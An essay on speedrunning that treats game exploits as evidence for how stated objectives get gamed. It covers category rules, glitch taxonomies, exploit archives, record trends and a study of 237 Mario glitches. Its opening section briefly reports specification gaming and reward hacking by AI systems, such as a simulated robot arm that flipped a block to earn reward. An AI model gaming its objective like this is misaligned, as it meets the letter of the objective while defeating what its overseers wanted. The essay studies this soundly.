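# Speedrunning exploits as evidence on how objectives get gamed

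## What is a speedrun, and whose objective does it game?

A speedrun is a playthrough of a video game in which the player tries to reach a defined end point as fast as possible. Arcade players were comparing race times by the early 1980s. The online hobby grew from 1993, when the shooter *Doom* let players record their play in files small enough to share. Speedrunners, who call themselves runners, have since run thousands of games. Their fastest routes often skip most of the game. Runners pass through walls, bypass long stretches of the story, or make the program jump to its closing credits.

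Nintendo's 1998 game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* shows how much time glitches can save. The player guides a boy called Link through a series of dungeons, collecting equipment and magical objects, until he can face the villain Ganon in his castle. On ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* page, an older leaderboard for the game, the best time without glitches is 3 hours, 35 minutes and 29 seconds, from May 2017. Scott (2024), in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes*, gives the record with glitches as 3 minutes and 51 seconds. The runner used arbitrary code execution, which means using ordinary button presses to make the console run instructions of the player's choosing.

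Both times are valid because they belong to different categories. A category is a named set of goals and restrictions under which runners of one game compare times. An any% run only has to reach the game's ending, by any route the category's rules do not forbid. A 100% run must also collect or complete everything on an agreed list, and a glitchless run must avoid whatever the game's community has agreed to call a glitch. The players of each game write these rules themselves and publish the results on leaderboards. The main host is Speedrun.com, which had boards for over 20,000 games by 2021. Volunteer moderators check the submissions, usually against a video. Glitches are allowed by default. For example, ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* allow runners, in almost all cases, to use any glitch that the category does not specifically ban.

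A leaderboard also needs an agreed way to measure time. Most communities use real time, which an outside timer measures between two fixed moments. For *Ocarina of Time*, the timer starts when the player selects "Yes" on the file screen and stops on the first frame of the cutscene after the last hit on Ganon. Others use in-game time, which the game itself records.

Some speedruns, called tool-assisted speedruns or TASes, are not played live. The maker works in an emulator (a program that imitates the console), advances the game one frame at a time and chooses the buttons for each frame, producing a file of inputs that anyone can replay. A TAS does not compete with live runs, but live runners can use it to estimate how fast the game can go. Eric Koziel, whom Kotaku named as the writer of SDA Knowledge Base's *What is a speedrun?*, described speedrunning in general in the same frame-by-frame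 way. A game typically reads the controller 60 times a second. If the controller had only two buttons, each reading could take one of four values (neither, A, B or both), so a single second of play could go 4<sup>60</sup> ways, or about 10<sup>36</sup>. For Koziel, a speedrun is an attempt to find the sequence of inputs that reaches the end in the fewest frames, regardless of what the designers hoped the player would do along the way.

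### Three layers of objective

In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) still credits them with the definition. When the objective is a reward used to train an AI system, researchers usually call it reward hacking. Specification gaming is the broader term and also covers what models do after training, as in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

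People do it too. One example in the DeepMind post is a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. The post's first machine example is a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The experimenters rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

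The Lego case has two things to distinguish, what the experimenters wanted and what their reward measured, but speedrunning has three. The game's designers wanted players to do certain things in a certain order. The game's code checks certain conditions before it opens a door or plays the ending. A run must also meet the community's category rules before it can go on the leaderboard. Different people wrote the code and the rules, often decades apart and for different purposes.

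The first two can easily differ. In the second half of *Ocarina of Time*, Link collects medallions from a series of temples before a bridge appears to Ganon's Castle. According to Fandom's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’*, the code checks for only two of them, the Shadow and Spirit medallions. A player who follows the story will have the others by then, but a runner who can beat those two temples with limited equipment does not need them.

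Writers on speedrunning have drawn similar distinctions, but their labels are confusing. Scully-Blaker's 2014 essay *A Practiced Practice* contrasts a game's implicit rules, which players assume because the game world suggests them (people do not walk through doors), with its explicit rules, which are whatever the code permits. He borrows a third term, imposed rules, from the games scholar Felan Parker for the rules a community adds. Koziel instead calls the game's own constraints implicit and the category's constraints explicit. Scully-Blaker's implicit rules are also a player's assumptions, and a player can be wrong about what the designers intended. It is safer to name each layer by its source (designers, code or category rules).

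### Dying on purpose

A small trick from *Ocarina of Time* shows all three. Early in the game, Link needs a bracelet from Darunia, the chief of Goron City, who gives it to him after hearing Saria's Song. Link learns the song from his friend Saria at the far end of a forest maze, then has to get back to Goron City.

In the 2016 route in ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Glitchless*, the runner takes damage on the way in until Link is at half health, learns the song, and then dies. The game revives Link at the entrance to the area, which saves the walk back through the maze. (A route for the later 3DS version, in ZeldaSpeedRuns' *All Dungeons*, specifies the entrance to the Sacred Forest Meadow.) Runners call this a deathwarp, which ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Common Terms and Abbreviations* defines as "dying to reset your location". The *Glitchless All Main Quests Beginner's Guide* offers a similar shortcut without dying,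 which is to save, reset the console, and start again from Link's house, next to the forest.

Nintendo's designers presumably meant death as a setback, since a player who dies in such games usually loses ground and has to cover it again, and it is hard to see what else the rule would be for. A runner who uses a deathwarp wants to be sent back, so the trick defeats the designers' purpose in a small way. The code still works normally. When Link's health reaches zero and the player chooses to continue, the program puts Link where it would after any other death there. The glitchless rules on ZeldaSpeedRuns also expressly allow "dying and continuing to change Link's position".

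The same rules forbid other uses of dying. A glitchless runner may not die on top of a switch to avoid pushing a block onto it, or die with a fairy ready to revive Link in order to boost him onto a ledge he could not otherwise reach. All three tricks begin with a deliberate death, and the game's code allows them all, so only the category rules distinguish between them.

A technique can be legal in one category and illegal in another. A locked door in the Temple of Time is supposed to keep Link out until he has finished the first three dungeons. Scully-Blaker describes how a well-timed sideways hop pushes Link's body slightly into the wall, from where he can jump through the door. Runners call this the Door of Time Skip. A skip is any exploit that avoids a part of the game the designers meant to be compulsory. The glitchless rules forbid this one because it involves going through walls, but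 runners can use it in categories without that ban.

### Glitches and unintended uses

The Door of Time Skip and the deathwarp both let players do something the designers did not plan, but only the skip is a glitch. It relies on the game malfunctioning, since a solid wall should stop Link. The deathwarp is an unintended use of a mechanic that works as designed.

Koziel illustrates the difference with Klotski, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player has to bring a red block out through a gap in the wall. If the programmer forgot to put a floor under one corner of the board, the red block can drop through the hole and end the puzzle early. If the floor is sound, the player can still save a move by first sliding some of the other blocks out through the exit to clear the way. This second case involves no bug, since nobody wrote a rule that the other blocks must stay on the board.

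The same distinction applies to ways of crossing a field in *Ocarina of Time*. According to TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs, Link covers flat ground faster by hopping sideways than by running. The hop is an ordinary dodge, so using it to travel is an unintended use. In a superslide, the runner rolls Link up to a bomb and starts to pick it up just before it explodes. If Link blocks the blast at the right instant, the unfinished pick-up keeps him sliding backwards at knockback speed for as long as his shield stays up. The superslide is a glitch, and the glitchless rules ban it by name.

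*Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) reports a comparable scheme from the games scholar James Newman, who sorts techniques into three groups. The first is hidden affordances, such as walking backwards because it is faster than walking forwards. The second is exploiting inconsistencies, such as clipping through a surface, and the third is manipulation and reconstruction. Runners often call the last two groups glitches, though there is no general agreement on this. The disagreement matters to anyone writing a rule for glitchless runs, and Ricksand's article *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* is about what belongs in such a run.

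The meaning of "exploit" varies even more from writer to writer. In its widest sense, the useful one for comparing all these techniques, it means any technique that gains time in a way the designers did not intend, including both glitches and unintended uses. Some writers reserve the word for unintended uses. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), which traces glitches to the same causes as other software bugs, uses "exploit" as a verb for what speedrunners do with glitches. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) uses "bug exploitation" in much the same sense. Scully-Blaker applies the noun to a *Super Mario Bros.* run that uses no game-breaking glitches, and counts among its exploits the Warp Zones, which are shortcuts the designers built into the game.

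### Are runners playing a different game?

One serious objection to calling any of this gaming comes from Hemmingsen (2020), who argues in *Code is Law* that speedrunning is a metagame, a new game that players build out of an existing one by adding their own goals and rules. The designers did not make this new game and have no authority over it, roughly as the builders of a swimming pool have no authority over a race held in it. Hemmingsen thinks a runner who ignores the designers' route is like someone who reads a novel's chapters out of order, who may miss what the author intended but breaks no rule.

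Runners like to say that code is law, and Hemmingsen takes this to mean a law of nature, which determines what is possible, rather than a rule that can be broken. If Link can pass through a wall, then that wall, as coded, lets him through. Hemmingsen compares glitches to the Fosbury Flop, the backward leap with which Dick Fosbury changed the high jump by using ordinary physics in a way that had not occurred to other jumpers. Glitches look more outrageous because game physics is much looser than real physics. Rugby players will never discover a way to step through an opponent, however long they train. Hemmingsen also has some evidence that runners don't think developers set the rules. When developers remove a glitch in an update, communities often keep running the old version.

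This is a convincing account of cheating, but specification gaming can happen without cheating, whenever behaviour meets someone's stated objective without achieving what they wanted. The robot arm that flipped its block broke no rule either, and for it, too, the simulator was physics. Krakovna and colleagues accept both views of such a case. Exploiting a loophole is a good sign to a researcher testing whether an algorithm can maximise whatever it is given, because it shows that the algorithm works, but it is a problem for someone who wants Lego blocks stacked. Hemmingsen describes speedrunning from the runner's side, and his description can be entirely right even if runners defeat the designers' purpose.

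Hemmingsen's comparison with the high jump breaks down over the designers' purpose. The Fosbury Flop got athletes over the bar, as the sport's creators intended, but the Door of Time Skip gets Link past a door without the three dungeons it was meant to make players finish first. Hemmingsen sees the difference and answers, in a note, that programmers do not make the rules of speedrunning. That settles who may disqualify a run, but not whether the skip defeats the door's purpose. His own theory also needs the designers' purpose, because it puts the wish to subvert that purpose at the centre of speedrunning, above skill and knowledge of the game.

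He is right that the relationship is odd. The designers never asked anyone to be quick, and they lose little when a runner skips their dungeons. Runners look for gaps because they enjoy finding them. Their exploits are therefore good evidence of how a check can fall short of an intention, but weaker evidence of what would lead someone or something that doesn't enjoy exploiting the gap to do it anyway.

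Hemmingsen does not pursue the point, but if the community is the author of the metagame, then it has an objective of its own, and the wording of that objective may not capture its purpose. Scully-Blaker describes a run of *Pokémon Yellow* in which the hero steps out of his house and into the Hall of Fame, where the game congratulates him on his victory although he owns no Pokémon. The play time on the screen is 0:00, so a community that ranked runs by that clock would have to accept that this one took no time. Runners also do not always want the fastest run their rules allow. Koziel writes that when someone discovers a trick that greatly reduces the any% time, others are often reluctant to take it up, because it changes the challenge they had set out to master. In *Ocarina of Time*, according to Scott, the category with the most active competition in early 2024 had 1,135 runners and was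 one that excludes a powerful family of memory tricks. Its name begins with "Defeat Ganon", which reaching the ending had turned out not to require.

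## How are exploits found and recorded, and what does the record miss?

Runners keep their discoveries in video archives, on leaderboards, in wikis and in a library of tool-assisted runs. Speed Demos Archive (SDA) opened in April 1998 to host recorded runs of the shooter *Quake*. Nolan Pflug, who ran the site, began accepting other games in 2004, and by March 2018 it had videos of more than 1,200 games. Players who know the game check each submission for cheating and quality of play before SDA accepts it, and the site publishes the runner's comments beside the video.

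Speedrun.com is far larger, with 4.5 million speedruns and 42,300 game communities by its operators' count. According to the site's *Knowledge Base*, a game's page has leaderboards and rules, along with links to guides and the community's chat server. A leaderboard entry shows that someone reached a time, but it doesn't have to explain how the tricks work.

TASVideos is the best place to check an exploit, because it requires the input file behind every run. These files play back the same way every time, and a file made on a modified game will not work on an unmodified one. The maker submits the file with notes on the tricks and the route, other members vote and comment, and after some days a judge from the community decides whether to publish it. The first check is whether the file plays back properly, according to *The Gold Split #18*, a Speedrun.com introduction to tool-assisted speedruns.

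An undated count on TASVideos lists 10,085 submissions and 6,909 published runs, of which 4,275 are current and the rest have been replaced by better runs. About three in ten submissions were therefore not published, presumably mostly because a judge rejected them or the maker withdrew them.

An input file proves only what happens on the emulator, and emulators reproduce consoles imperfectly. Ukikipedia's *List of unsolved glitches* includes an unexplained crash near a submarine in *Super Mario 64* that people have encountered on emulators. TASVideos members also play input files back on real consoles, which is a stronger test.

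Ukikipedia is a wiki that runners and TAS makers built to hold everything they know about *Super Mario 64*. Explanations of exploits are usually found on wikis. For example, The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* quotes the lines of code behind a bug that makes a large enemy vanish without dying. Although the game is one of the most studied in the hobby, that page is a stub with a request for readers to add more bugs. Wikis also define their terms differently. The *Super Mario 64* page on TASVideos defines a glitch as an action that abuses the game's mechanics and a trick as one that does not, and says these definitions apply only to that page. Adding up the glitches on several wikis would therefore mean counting different things.

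### How runners search

People find some exploits by reading the game's code. Volunteers have decompiled *Super Mario 64*, turning the machine instructions on the cartridge back into source code that a person can follow. A reader can then spot a mistake before anyone has run into it in play, though exploiting it can take much more work than finding it. In a TASVideos forum thread by Patashu, Personman and colleagues, one post quotes a programmer who found a mistake after a quick look at the code. If the stored sound setting is too large, pressing the sound option on the file select screen makes the game write to memory it should not touch. The programmer gave up trying to exploit this. A forum member called nim, who knows the code well, thought the most anyone could do with it was crash the game or perhaps garble some of its models.

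Emulators let people experiment on a game as it runs. A save state stores the whole state of the game, so a TAS maker can try an input, look at the result, go back and try another. Other tools show the values in the console's memory as they change, such as Mario's horizontal speed or the output of the random number generator. A TAS maker can use these values to work out why a character moved an unexpected distance on a particular frame.

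Live runners mostly contribute by repetition. A top runner can need thousands of attempts to improve on a personal best, and practises single tricks with save states in between. Part of this work is finding out whether a person can do what a TAS does. For example, the flagpole glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* shortens the end-of-level scene in which the flag comes down. TAS makers used it for years while runners thought it impossible by hand. In September 2016 the glitch hunter Chris Milling, known as sockfolder, found a method that worked consistently, and a runner broke the world record the next month.

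Some glitches are discovered by accident. In 2018 a Japanese runner of *Super Mario 64* fell off a slide in the level Cool, Cool Mountain and hit the console in frustration. When Mario jumped back into the painting that leads to that level, he arrived in a haunted house instead. An accident like this becomes an exploit only if someone works out how to reproduce it.

Programs also do some of the searching. Each time a TAS maker loads a save state and records new inputs, the emulator adds one to the file's rerecord count. The average for published runs on TASVideos is 210,886. A 76-second run of the Nintendo game *Sprilo* has more than 157,000 rerecords for every frame, or about 718 million in all, far more than a person could make by hand. According to a post in *Movie statistics and rerecords*, bots had generated 99.9% of the rerecords in many submissions, and other counts were wrong because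 the maker had lost or altered them. A *Dr. Sudoku* run of over two hours has about eight.

Automated search was therefore an ordinary part of making TASes before 2025. The evidence mostly shows programs looking for better inputs, which is not quite the same as looking for new glitches. It also does not show that AI was hunting glitches by 2025 or 2026, since a rerecord looks the same whether a simple script or a trained model chose the buttons. People outside the hobby tend to overestimate how much AI is involved. One common misconception listed in *The Biggest Myth in Speedrunning History* (LunaticJ, 2024) is that TASBot, a device that plays input files back on real consoles, is a machine-learning system.

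### The case of the flipped bit

LunaticJ mainly discusses an accident that nobody has managed to repeat. On 21 September 2013, two runners were racing to collect 70 stars in *Super Mario 64*. One of them, DOTA_Teabag, was in Tick Tock Clock, a level inside a giant clock, when Mario shot straight up past the platform above him and landed on it, skipping part of the climb.

Runners already knew one way to make Mario warp upwards, but it needs a ceiling he can hang from, and Tick Tock Clock has none. In August 2015 a TAS maker called pannenkoek2012 offered $1,000 for an input file that reproduced the Tick Tock Clock warp in an emulator. He is known for trying to collect all 120 stars with as few jump button presses as possible, so a new way to go up without jumping would have been very useful to him.

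Two days later he tested the idea that a single bit of the console's memory had changed. The game stores Mario's height as a floating-point number, a format that works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and the rest for the digits. He changed the first byte of the height from 197 to 196, or from 11000101 to 11000100 in binary. This switched off one bit of the exponent, which divided the height by four. Mario's height was negative at that point in the level, so the change moved him much higher up. The result looked a lot like the original clip, though LunaticJ points out that they do not match exactly.

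This made a flipped bit the leading hypothesis, but did not explain what had flipped it. YouTube commenters suggested a cosmic ray, since particles from space can occasionally disturb computer memory. In September 2020 the website TheGamer reported the cosmic ray as fact, and a year later the educational channel Veritasium repeated the claim in a video that has had about 20 million views. The story had meanwhile reached a mailing list on system safety, where a reply in *Cosmic Ray(?) Bit Flip* (2021) called the cosmic ray "an assumption well beyond any evidence" and added that impurities in the chip would be a more likely cause of such a flip near sea level.

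The *Super Mario 64* experts in the thread by Patashu and colleagues don't believe a cosmic ray caused the warp either. They think the hardware failed. According to nim, people had spent many hundreds of hours looking for the warp in the decompiled code, and ruling out a software cause was one of the main reasons for decompiling the game. Another forum member doubted that anyone understood the code well enough to rule out a legitimate sequence of inputs. This objection is fair in principle, because it is hard to prove by reading a large program that something cannot happen.

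Some evidence points to a hardware fault, although none of it comes from the moment of the warp. DOTA_Teabag wrote in 2018 that the cartridge often had to sit at an odd angle before the game would start. Another TAS maker then bought and tested the console and cartridge, but found nothing notable and could not reproduce the warp. In May 2020 a moving bar in the same level suddenly jumped downwards for a different runner, and Mario's shadow went wrong for single frames. Ukikipedia's *Tick Tock Clock* gives a preliminary analysis in which one changed bit would explain each of these glitches. The same thing then happened to the same runner again, as one would expect from a bad console but not from a stray particle. So a failing Nintendo 64 can apparently move objects in this way, but this does not show that DOTA_Teabag's did. The warp may not have involved a flipped bit at all. As nim suggested,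 an electrical disturbance could have corrupted the animation data while the console was reading it from the cartridge.

LunaticJ's argument against a flipped bit in a later case, where Mario dropped by about 900 units, only holds for whole numbers. He argues that a flip always changes a number by a power of two, but a flip in the exponent of a floating-point number multiplies or divides the value, so a height of 1,800 could drop to 900.

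Ukikipedia still lists the warp as unsolved, with one known occurrence that "may be hardware related". The only evidence was a low-quality video stream. Small joystick movements often shift Mario by less than a pixel, so nobody can recover the runner's exact inputs from the video. An input file that reproduced the warp would have quickly settled most of the argument.

### What long search does to a record

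*Super Mario Bros.*, released in 1985, is probably the best example of what happens when good players search one game for decades. The any% run uses two hidden warp zones to play only 8 of the 32 levels. The world record has improved by about six seconds, or 2%, since 2007, and most of that improvement came from glitches that runners found or learned to do by hand.

| Date | Runner | Time | What was new |
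|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Casion | 9:51 | Earliest known speedrun |
| 2007 | Andrew Gardikis | 5:00.355 | A wrong warp (a glitch that sends Mario somewhere the game did not mean to) and a wall jump |
| June 2014 | Blubbler | 4:57.693 | The Bullet Bill glitch |
| January 2016 | darbian | 4:57.427 | The Bullet Bill glitch and a harder wrong warp in one run |
| April 2016 | darbian | 4:57.260 | The same two glitches and a well-played World 8-4 |
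| October 2016 | Kosmic | 4:57.194 | The flagpole glitch by hand |
| September 2018 | Kosmic | 4:55.913 | Passing through a wall in World 1-2 |
| April 2021 | Niftski | 4:54.948 | The flagpole glitch and faster acceleration in World 8-1 |
| September 2023 | Niftski | 4:54.631 | A still harder wrong warp in World 4-2 |
| October 2026 | Niftski | 4:54.299 | Time saved in the last level |

The game's code makes these gains come in steps. The game moves on to the next level only when an internal counter resets, which happens every 21 frames, or about a third of a second. Runners compare this to a bus schedule, because finishing a level slightly earlier saves time only if Mario catches an earlier bus. In every level before the last, the 2023 run caught the same bus as the best TAS. The last level has no such wait, so every frame counts there, and it is the only place where runners have been able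 to save time since.

The gap between the *Super Mario Bros.* record and a perfect run has shrunk very quickly in 2026. Walker (2026), in *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection*, put it at six frames on 11 August. Days later it was four frames, according to TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (2026). Niftski's run of 4:54.299 on 31 October reduced it to two frames, or about 33 milliseconds (Velasco, 2026, *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy*).

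"Perfect" here means 4:54.265, the time of a 2019 TAS that obeys the rules for live runs. (A TAS that also presses left and right at once, which those rules forbid, takes 4:54.032.) The 2019 run beat the previous TAS by one frame and is the fastest that anyone has built from known techniques, but nobody has proved that it is the limit. Runners have been wrong about perfection before. In early 2016 darbian set out to achieve what he considered the perfect run, with every trick that a human could then do, and that April he did it in 4:57.260. The new flagpole method appeared five months later, and the record is now almost three seconds faster.

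In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) looked for a general pattern in how records fall. They wanted to forecast progress on AI benchmarks, but even the benchmarks with the most record improvements had only about 15 each, whereas speedrunning has long series that all measure the same thing. They took the 100 most popular games on Speedrun.com in October 2022 and kept every category with at least 50 world records, which gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records.

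They modelled the size of each improvement as

log log(R<sub>t</sub> / R<sub>t+1</sub>) = α + β log t + ε

where R<sub>t</sub> is the t-th record in a category, α and β vary from category to category, and ε is random error. In other words, the relative improvement shrinks as a power of the number of records so far. Over the first 50 records, α averaged about −2.48 and β about −0.93. With those values the first new record typically cuts the time by about 8%, the tenth by 1% and the fiftieth by 0.2%.

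The value of β also determines whether the model's predicted times level off at some limit above zero, as they do if β is below −1, or keep falling towards zero, which is impossible in a real game. The estimates are so close to −1 that Erdil and Sevilla could not determine which applies to a typical category, so the curve can't be used to predict how fast a game could eventually be completed.

The model is modestly useful for forecasting. After seeing only the first ten records in each category, it predicted the size of later improvements with an average error of 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for assuming no improvement. On a measure that weights large errors more heavily, the advantage nearly disappears (3.20% against 3.33%), because every method tested badly missed a few very large improvements. The 95% interval for the size of any one improvement is also very wide, with the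 top about 54 times the bottom. In a few series, progress suddenly sped up after a slow period, but there were too few of these breaks to model.

Those large improvements matter most for studying exploits. The data contain only times and dates, so they don't show whether an improvement came from a new glitch or cleaner play. I still expect that many of the biggest drops came from new skips, since it is hard to save a large part of a run just by playing better.

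The time between successive records is roughly constant or grows slowly. If runners were drawing attempts at random from a fixed pool, the gaps would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record, because beating a time in the best 10% takes about ten attempts, beating one in the best 5% takes about twenty, and so on. So either runners are making more and more attempts or the attempts are getting better, as they would when runners share new techniques. Erdil and Sevilla are cautious about such explanations, because one can fit almost any series by letting the rate of attempts vary freely.

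### What the record misses

A single published input file that reaches the credits without the intended steps is close to proof that the code allowed those steps to be skipped. It is much harder to tell from these archives how common exploits are, or how difficult they are to find, because nobody collected the entries as a sample.

Speedrunners' attention is spread very unevenly across games. *Super Mario Bros.* has had over 2,000 runners, while many games have had a handful. Erdil and Sevilla found only 25 categories with 50 or more records among the 100 most popular games, and widening the search to the 1,000 most popular raised that to just 53. If a game has no known skips, it may be solidly built, or nobody may have spent a few thousand hours looking for them. Readers therefore cannot use the number of known glitches to rank games or studios by how carefully they wrote their code, or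 infer from the famous cases that most games can be broken so badly.

The archives also over-represent glitches that are useful or fun to watch. A glitch that loses time has no place in a speedrun, and judges at TASVideos choose what to publish. This distorts any breakdown by type. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* classifies 237 glitches, but players chose which ones to document, and harmless or dull ones are probably underrepresented. The record therefore can't show what fraction of a program's flaws help reach an objective. Players with unusual goals correct for this a little. Someone trying to avoid the jump button, for example, will document movements that an any% runner would ignore.

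Failed searches mostly go unrecorded. A runner who spends a month trying to get Link through a door and fails has little reason to publish a report, and leaderboards have no place for one. The search for the upwarp is an exception, because it had a bounty and the puzzle annoyed people. Without records of failures, we can't work out how many hours of searching a typical exploit takes, or how reassured to be when a given amount of searching finds nothing.

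Some discoveries stay private, at least for a while. A runner with a new trick has a reason to keep it quiet until they have set the record, and much of what the community does share is in chat servers. In the thread by Patashu and colleagues, the experts kept telling the sceptic to join the *Super Mario 64* Discord server, where the real work was going on. A glitch's first public appearance therefore gives only the latest possible date of its discovery, and estimates of how long flaws went unnoticed will tend to be too long. Leaderboards have also accepted forged runs, so a recorded time is weaker evidence than it seems if it comes without a method others can reproduce.

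The record also misses exploits that nobody has found. Runners hunted for years for Barrier Skip in *The Wind Waker*, and all that time the archives looked just as they would have if the skip were impossible. Software testers can sometimes estimate how many bugs remain by having two teams search separately and counting the bugs that both find. If the overlap is small, many more probably remain. This method works poorly for speedrunning because runners share what they find and then all look in the same places. A game's list of known exploits is a minimum, and there is no good way to tell from the list how many more exist.

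## Which flaws in a game do the exploits use?

Most glitches come from the same kinds of programming mistakes as bugs in other software. The most detailed evidence is *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, in which Llewellyn Forward, Io Limmer, Joseph Hallett and Dan Page sorted 237 glitches by the mistake that probably caused each one. The glitches come from three two-dimensional Nintendo games, *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) and *Super Mario World* (1990), and a three-dimensional one, *Super Mario 64* (1996).

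### Sorting 237 glitches

Forward and colleagues took their list of glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan encyclopedia. They reproduced all but three of the 122 glitches in the 2D games. They were not skilled enough at *Super Mario 64* to reproduce its 115 glitches, so they relied on other players' demonstrations.

They gave each glitch a code for the underlying mistake, starting from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes run by the non-profit MITRE. Twenty-five codes from the catalogue fitted at least one glitch. The researchers wrote seven new codes for the remaining 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total. They then grouped the 32 codes under the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, an older scheme for classifying software flaws that has eight groups despite its name.

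| Kind of flaw | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 | 1996 | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state (steps in the wrong order, or old values left behind) | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Errors (bad handling of situations nobody planned for) | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input validation (mainly numbers or data that do not fit the space for them) | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
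| Code quality (mainly missing checks) | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
| Environment (badly drawn boundaries in the levels) | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Interface misuse (one part of the program using another wrongly) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

The paper's text puts input validation at a third of the glitches, but its counts give 18%. No glitch fell into the remaining two groups, security features and encapsulation (the separation between parts of a program). The games had no software copy protection to break, and flaws in encapsulation are hard to recognise without reading the code.

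The only case of interface misuse involves the Monty Moles in *Super Mario 64*, which pop out of holes to attack Mario. When he kills one, the game picks another hole near him for it to come out of next. If the player kills a mole from far away with a thrown bomb, no hole is close enough. The function that looks for a hole then returns an empty result, and the game crashes when it tries to use that result.

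Many glitches on the wiki, such as crashes and one that only restarts the music, are of no use to speedrunners, so the percentages cover much more than the glitches that save time. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) note in *We Call This Controller Skip* that even runners often don't know what use a new glitch has, and that a useful one may be too harmless for a game's testers to care about. How common a flaw is is also a poor guide to how much time it can save. Only ten of the 237 glitches involve reading or writing beyond the proper area of memory, but runs that jump straight to the credits often depend on corrupted memory.

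### Early checks and leftover values

In *Super Mario 64*, a turtle called Koopa the Quick races Mario up a mountain to a flagpole. Forward and colleagues describe how to beat him in zero seconds. Passing close to Koopa in mid-air triggers the race, but the race and its clock don't start until Mario lands. The player keeps Mario in the air by firing him from one cannon to the next until he comes down at the flagpole. The race then starts, and it ends immediately because Mario is already at the finish. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario 64 glitches* describes another method, in which Mario does a triple jump near Koopa and flies off with a winged cap.

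Both methods work because the game checks whether Mario is near Koopa and acts on the result later, without checking again. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The researchers found 17 glitches of this type in *Super Mario 64* and none in the older games.

A more useful exploit involves MIPS, a rabbit that Mario can catch and carry. The game checks that Mario is within bounds while he holds the rabbit. When he puts it down, the game moves him back a few pixels, because his model takes up more room with the rabbit than without it. The game doesn't check his new position. If he is standing with his back to a locked door, the move can put him through it, into a part of the castle he shouldn't be able to enter yet.

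The most common single mistake is incomplete cleanup, which accounts for 32 glitches. The game sets a value for some situation and fails to reset it when the situation ends. In World 5-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, Mario can climb a vine to a bonus area in the sky. The Mushroom Kingdom's *Super Mario Bros. (NES)* explains how to use this vine to produce a glitch that players call the invisible vine. Once Mario's head passes the fourth leaf, the game climbs for him. If an enemy's hammer kills him at that point, he restarts the level and a vine he can climb grows in front of him, hidden by the scenery.

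A vine normally grows out of the ground when Mario arrives in the bonus area. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches* suggests that if he dies on the way, the game does not clear its record that he is going there, so the vine appears where he restarts. A two-player version of the glitch, discovered almost 30 years after the game's release, supports this explanation. If Luigi, the second player's character, dies on the vine in World 5-2, a vine can come up in World 1-2 during Mario's turn. Mario has not been near a vine, so the record must have survived the change of player.

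An out-of-date value also makes the wrong warp in the *Super Mario Bros.* record possible. According to TASVideos, the game uses one variable to store where the pipes and vines on the current screen lead, and updates it when the screen has scrolled far enough. In World 4-2, a hidden vine leads to a warp zone, and a pipe further on leads elsewhere. The runner makes Mario jump backwards into the edges of blocks, which briefly stops the scrolling while Mario keeps moving. This puts him further right on the screen than usual, so he reaches the pipe before the variable changes. The pipe then takes him to the warp zone, so the runner doesn't have to make the vine appear.

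### Repairs, boundaries and working code

*Super Mario Bros.* lets Mario move into solid objects such as walls, then pushes him out. It pushes him in the opposite direction to the player's steering, which usually works because someone who runs into a wall is usually steering towards it. But if the player starts to steer away from the wall just as the push begins, the game pushes Mario further in. After a few jumps inside the wall, he can walk through to the other side. Players call this moonwalking because he faces backwards as he goes.

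Forward and colleagues call this flaw "improper correction of illegal state" and found only three examples. The programmers evidently knew that Mario would sometimes end up inside walls, and wrote code to correct it. The correction relies on Mario having come from the side opposite the direction the player is steering, and a player can make that false by pressing one button.

Passing through a wall in World 1-2 also leads to the most famous glitch in the game, which depends on two flaws. One lets Mario through the wall, and the other lets him enter a warp zone pipe before the game has loaded the right destination. The first pipe then sends him to World 36. The screen shows the 36 as a blank, so players call it World −1 or the Minus World. In the original cartridge version, it is an endless underwater level, so it is useless to a runner.

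A badly drawn boundary is a mistake in a level's layout. In *Super Mario 64*, the castle roof should be out of reach until the player has collected all 120 stars, but a player can get onto it early with a precise jump off one of the boundary walls. Sixteen of the 20 boundary glitches are in this game, perhaps because a three-dimensional level has many more surfaces to line up.

The researchers' other example of a bad boundary is less convincing. One star is behind a gate, and players normally have to free a large enemy next to it, called a Chain Chomp, to reach the star. If Mario stands with his back to the gate and throws a swollen bomb, he passes through the gate backwards. The rabbit exploit looks very similar, but the researchers attributed that one to an early check. The two exploits may have different causes, but it would be difficult to tell from watching them.

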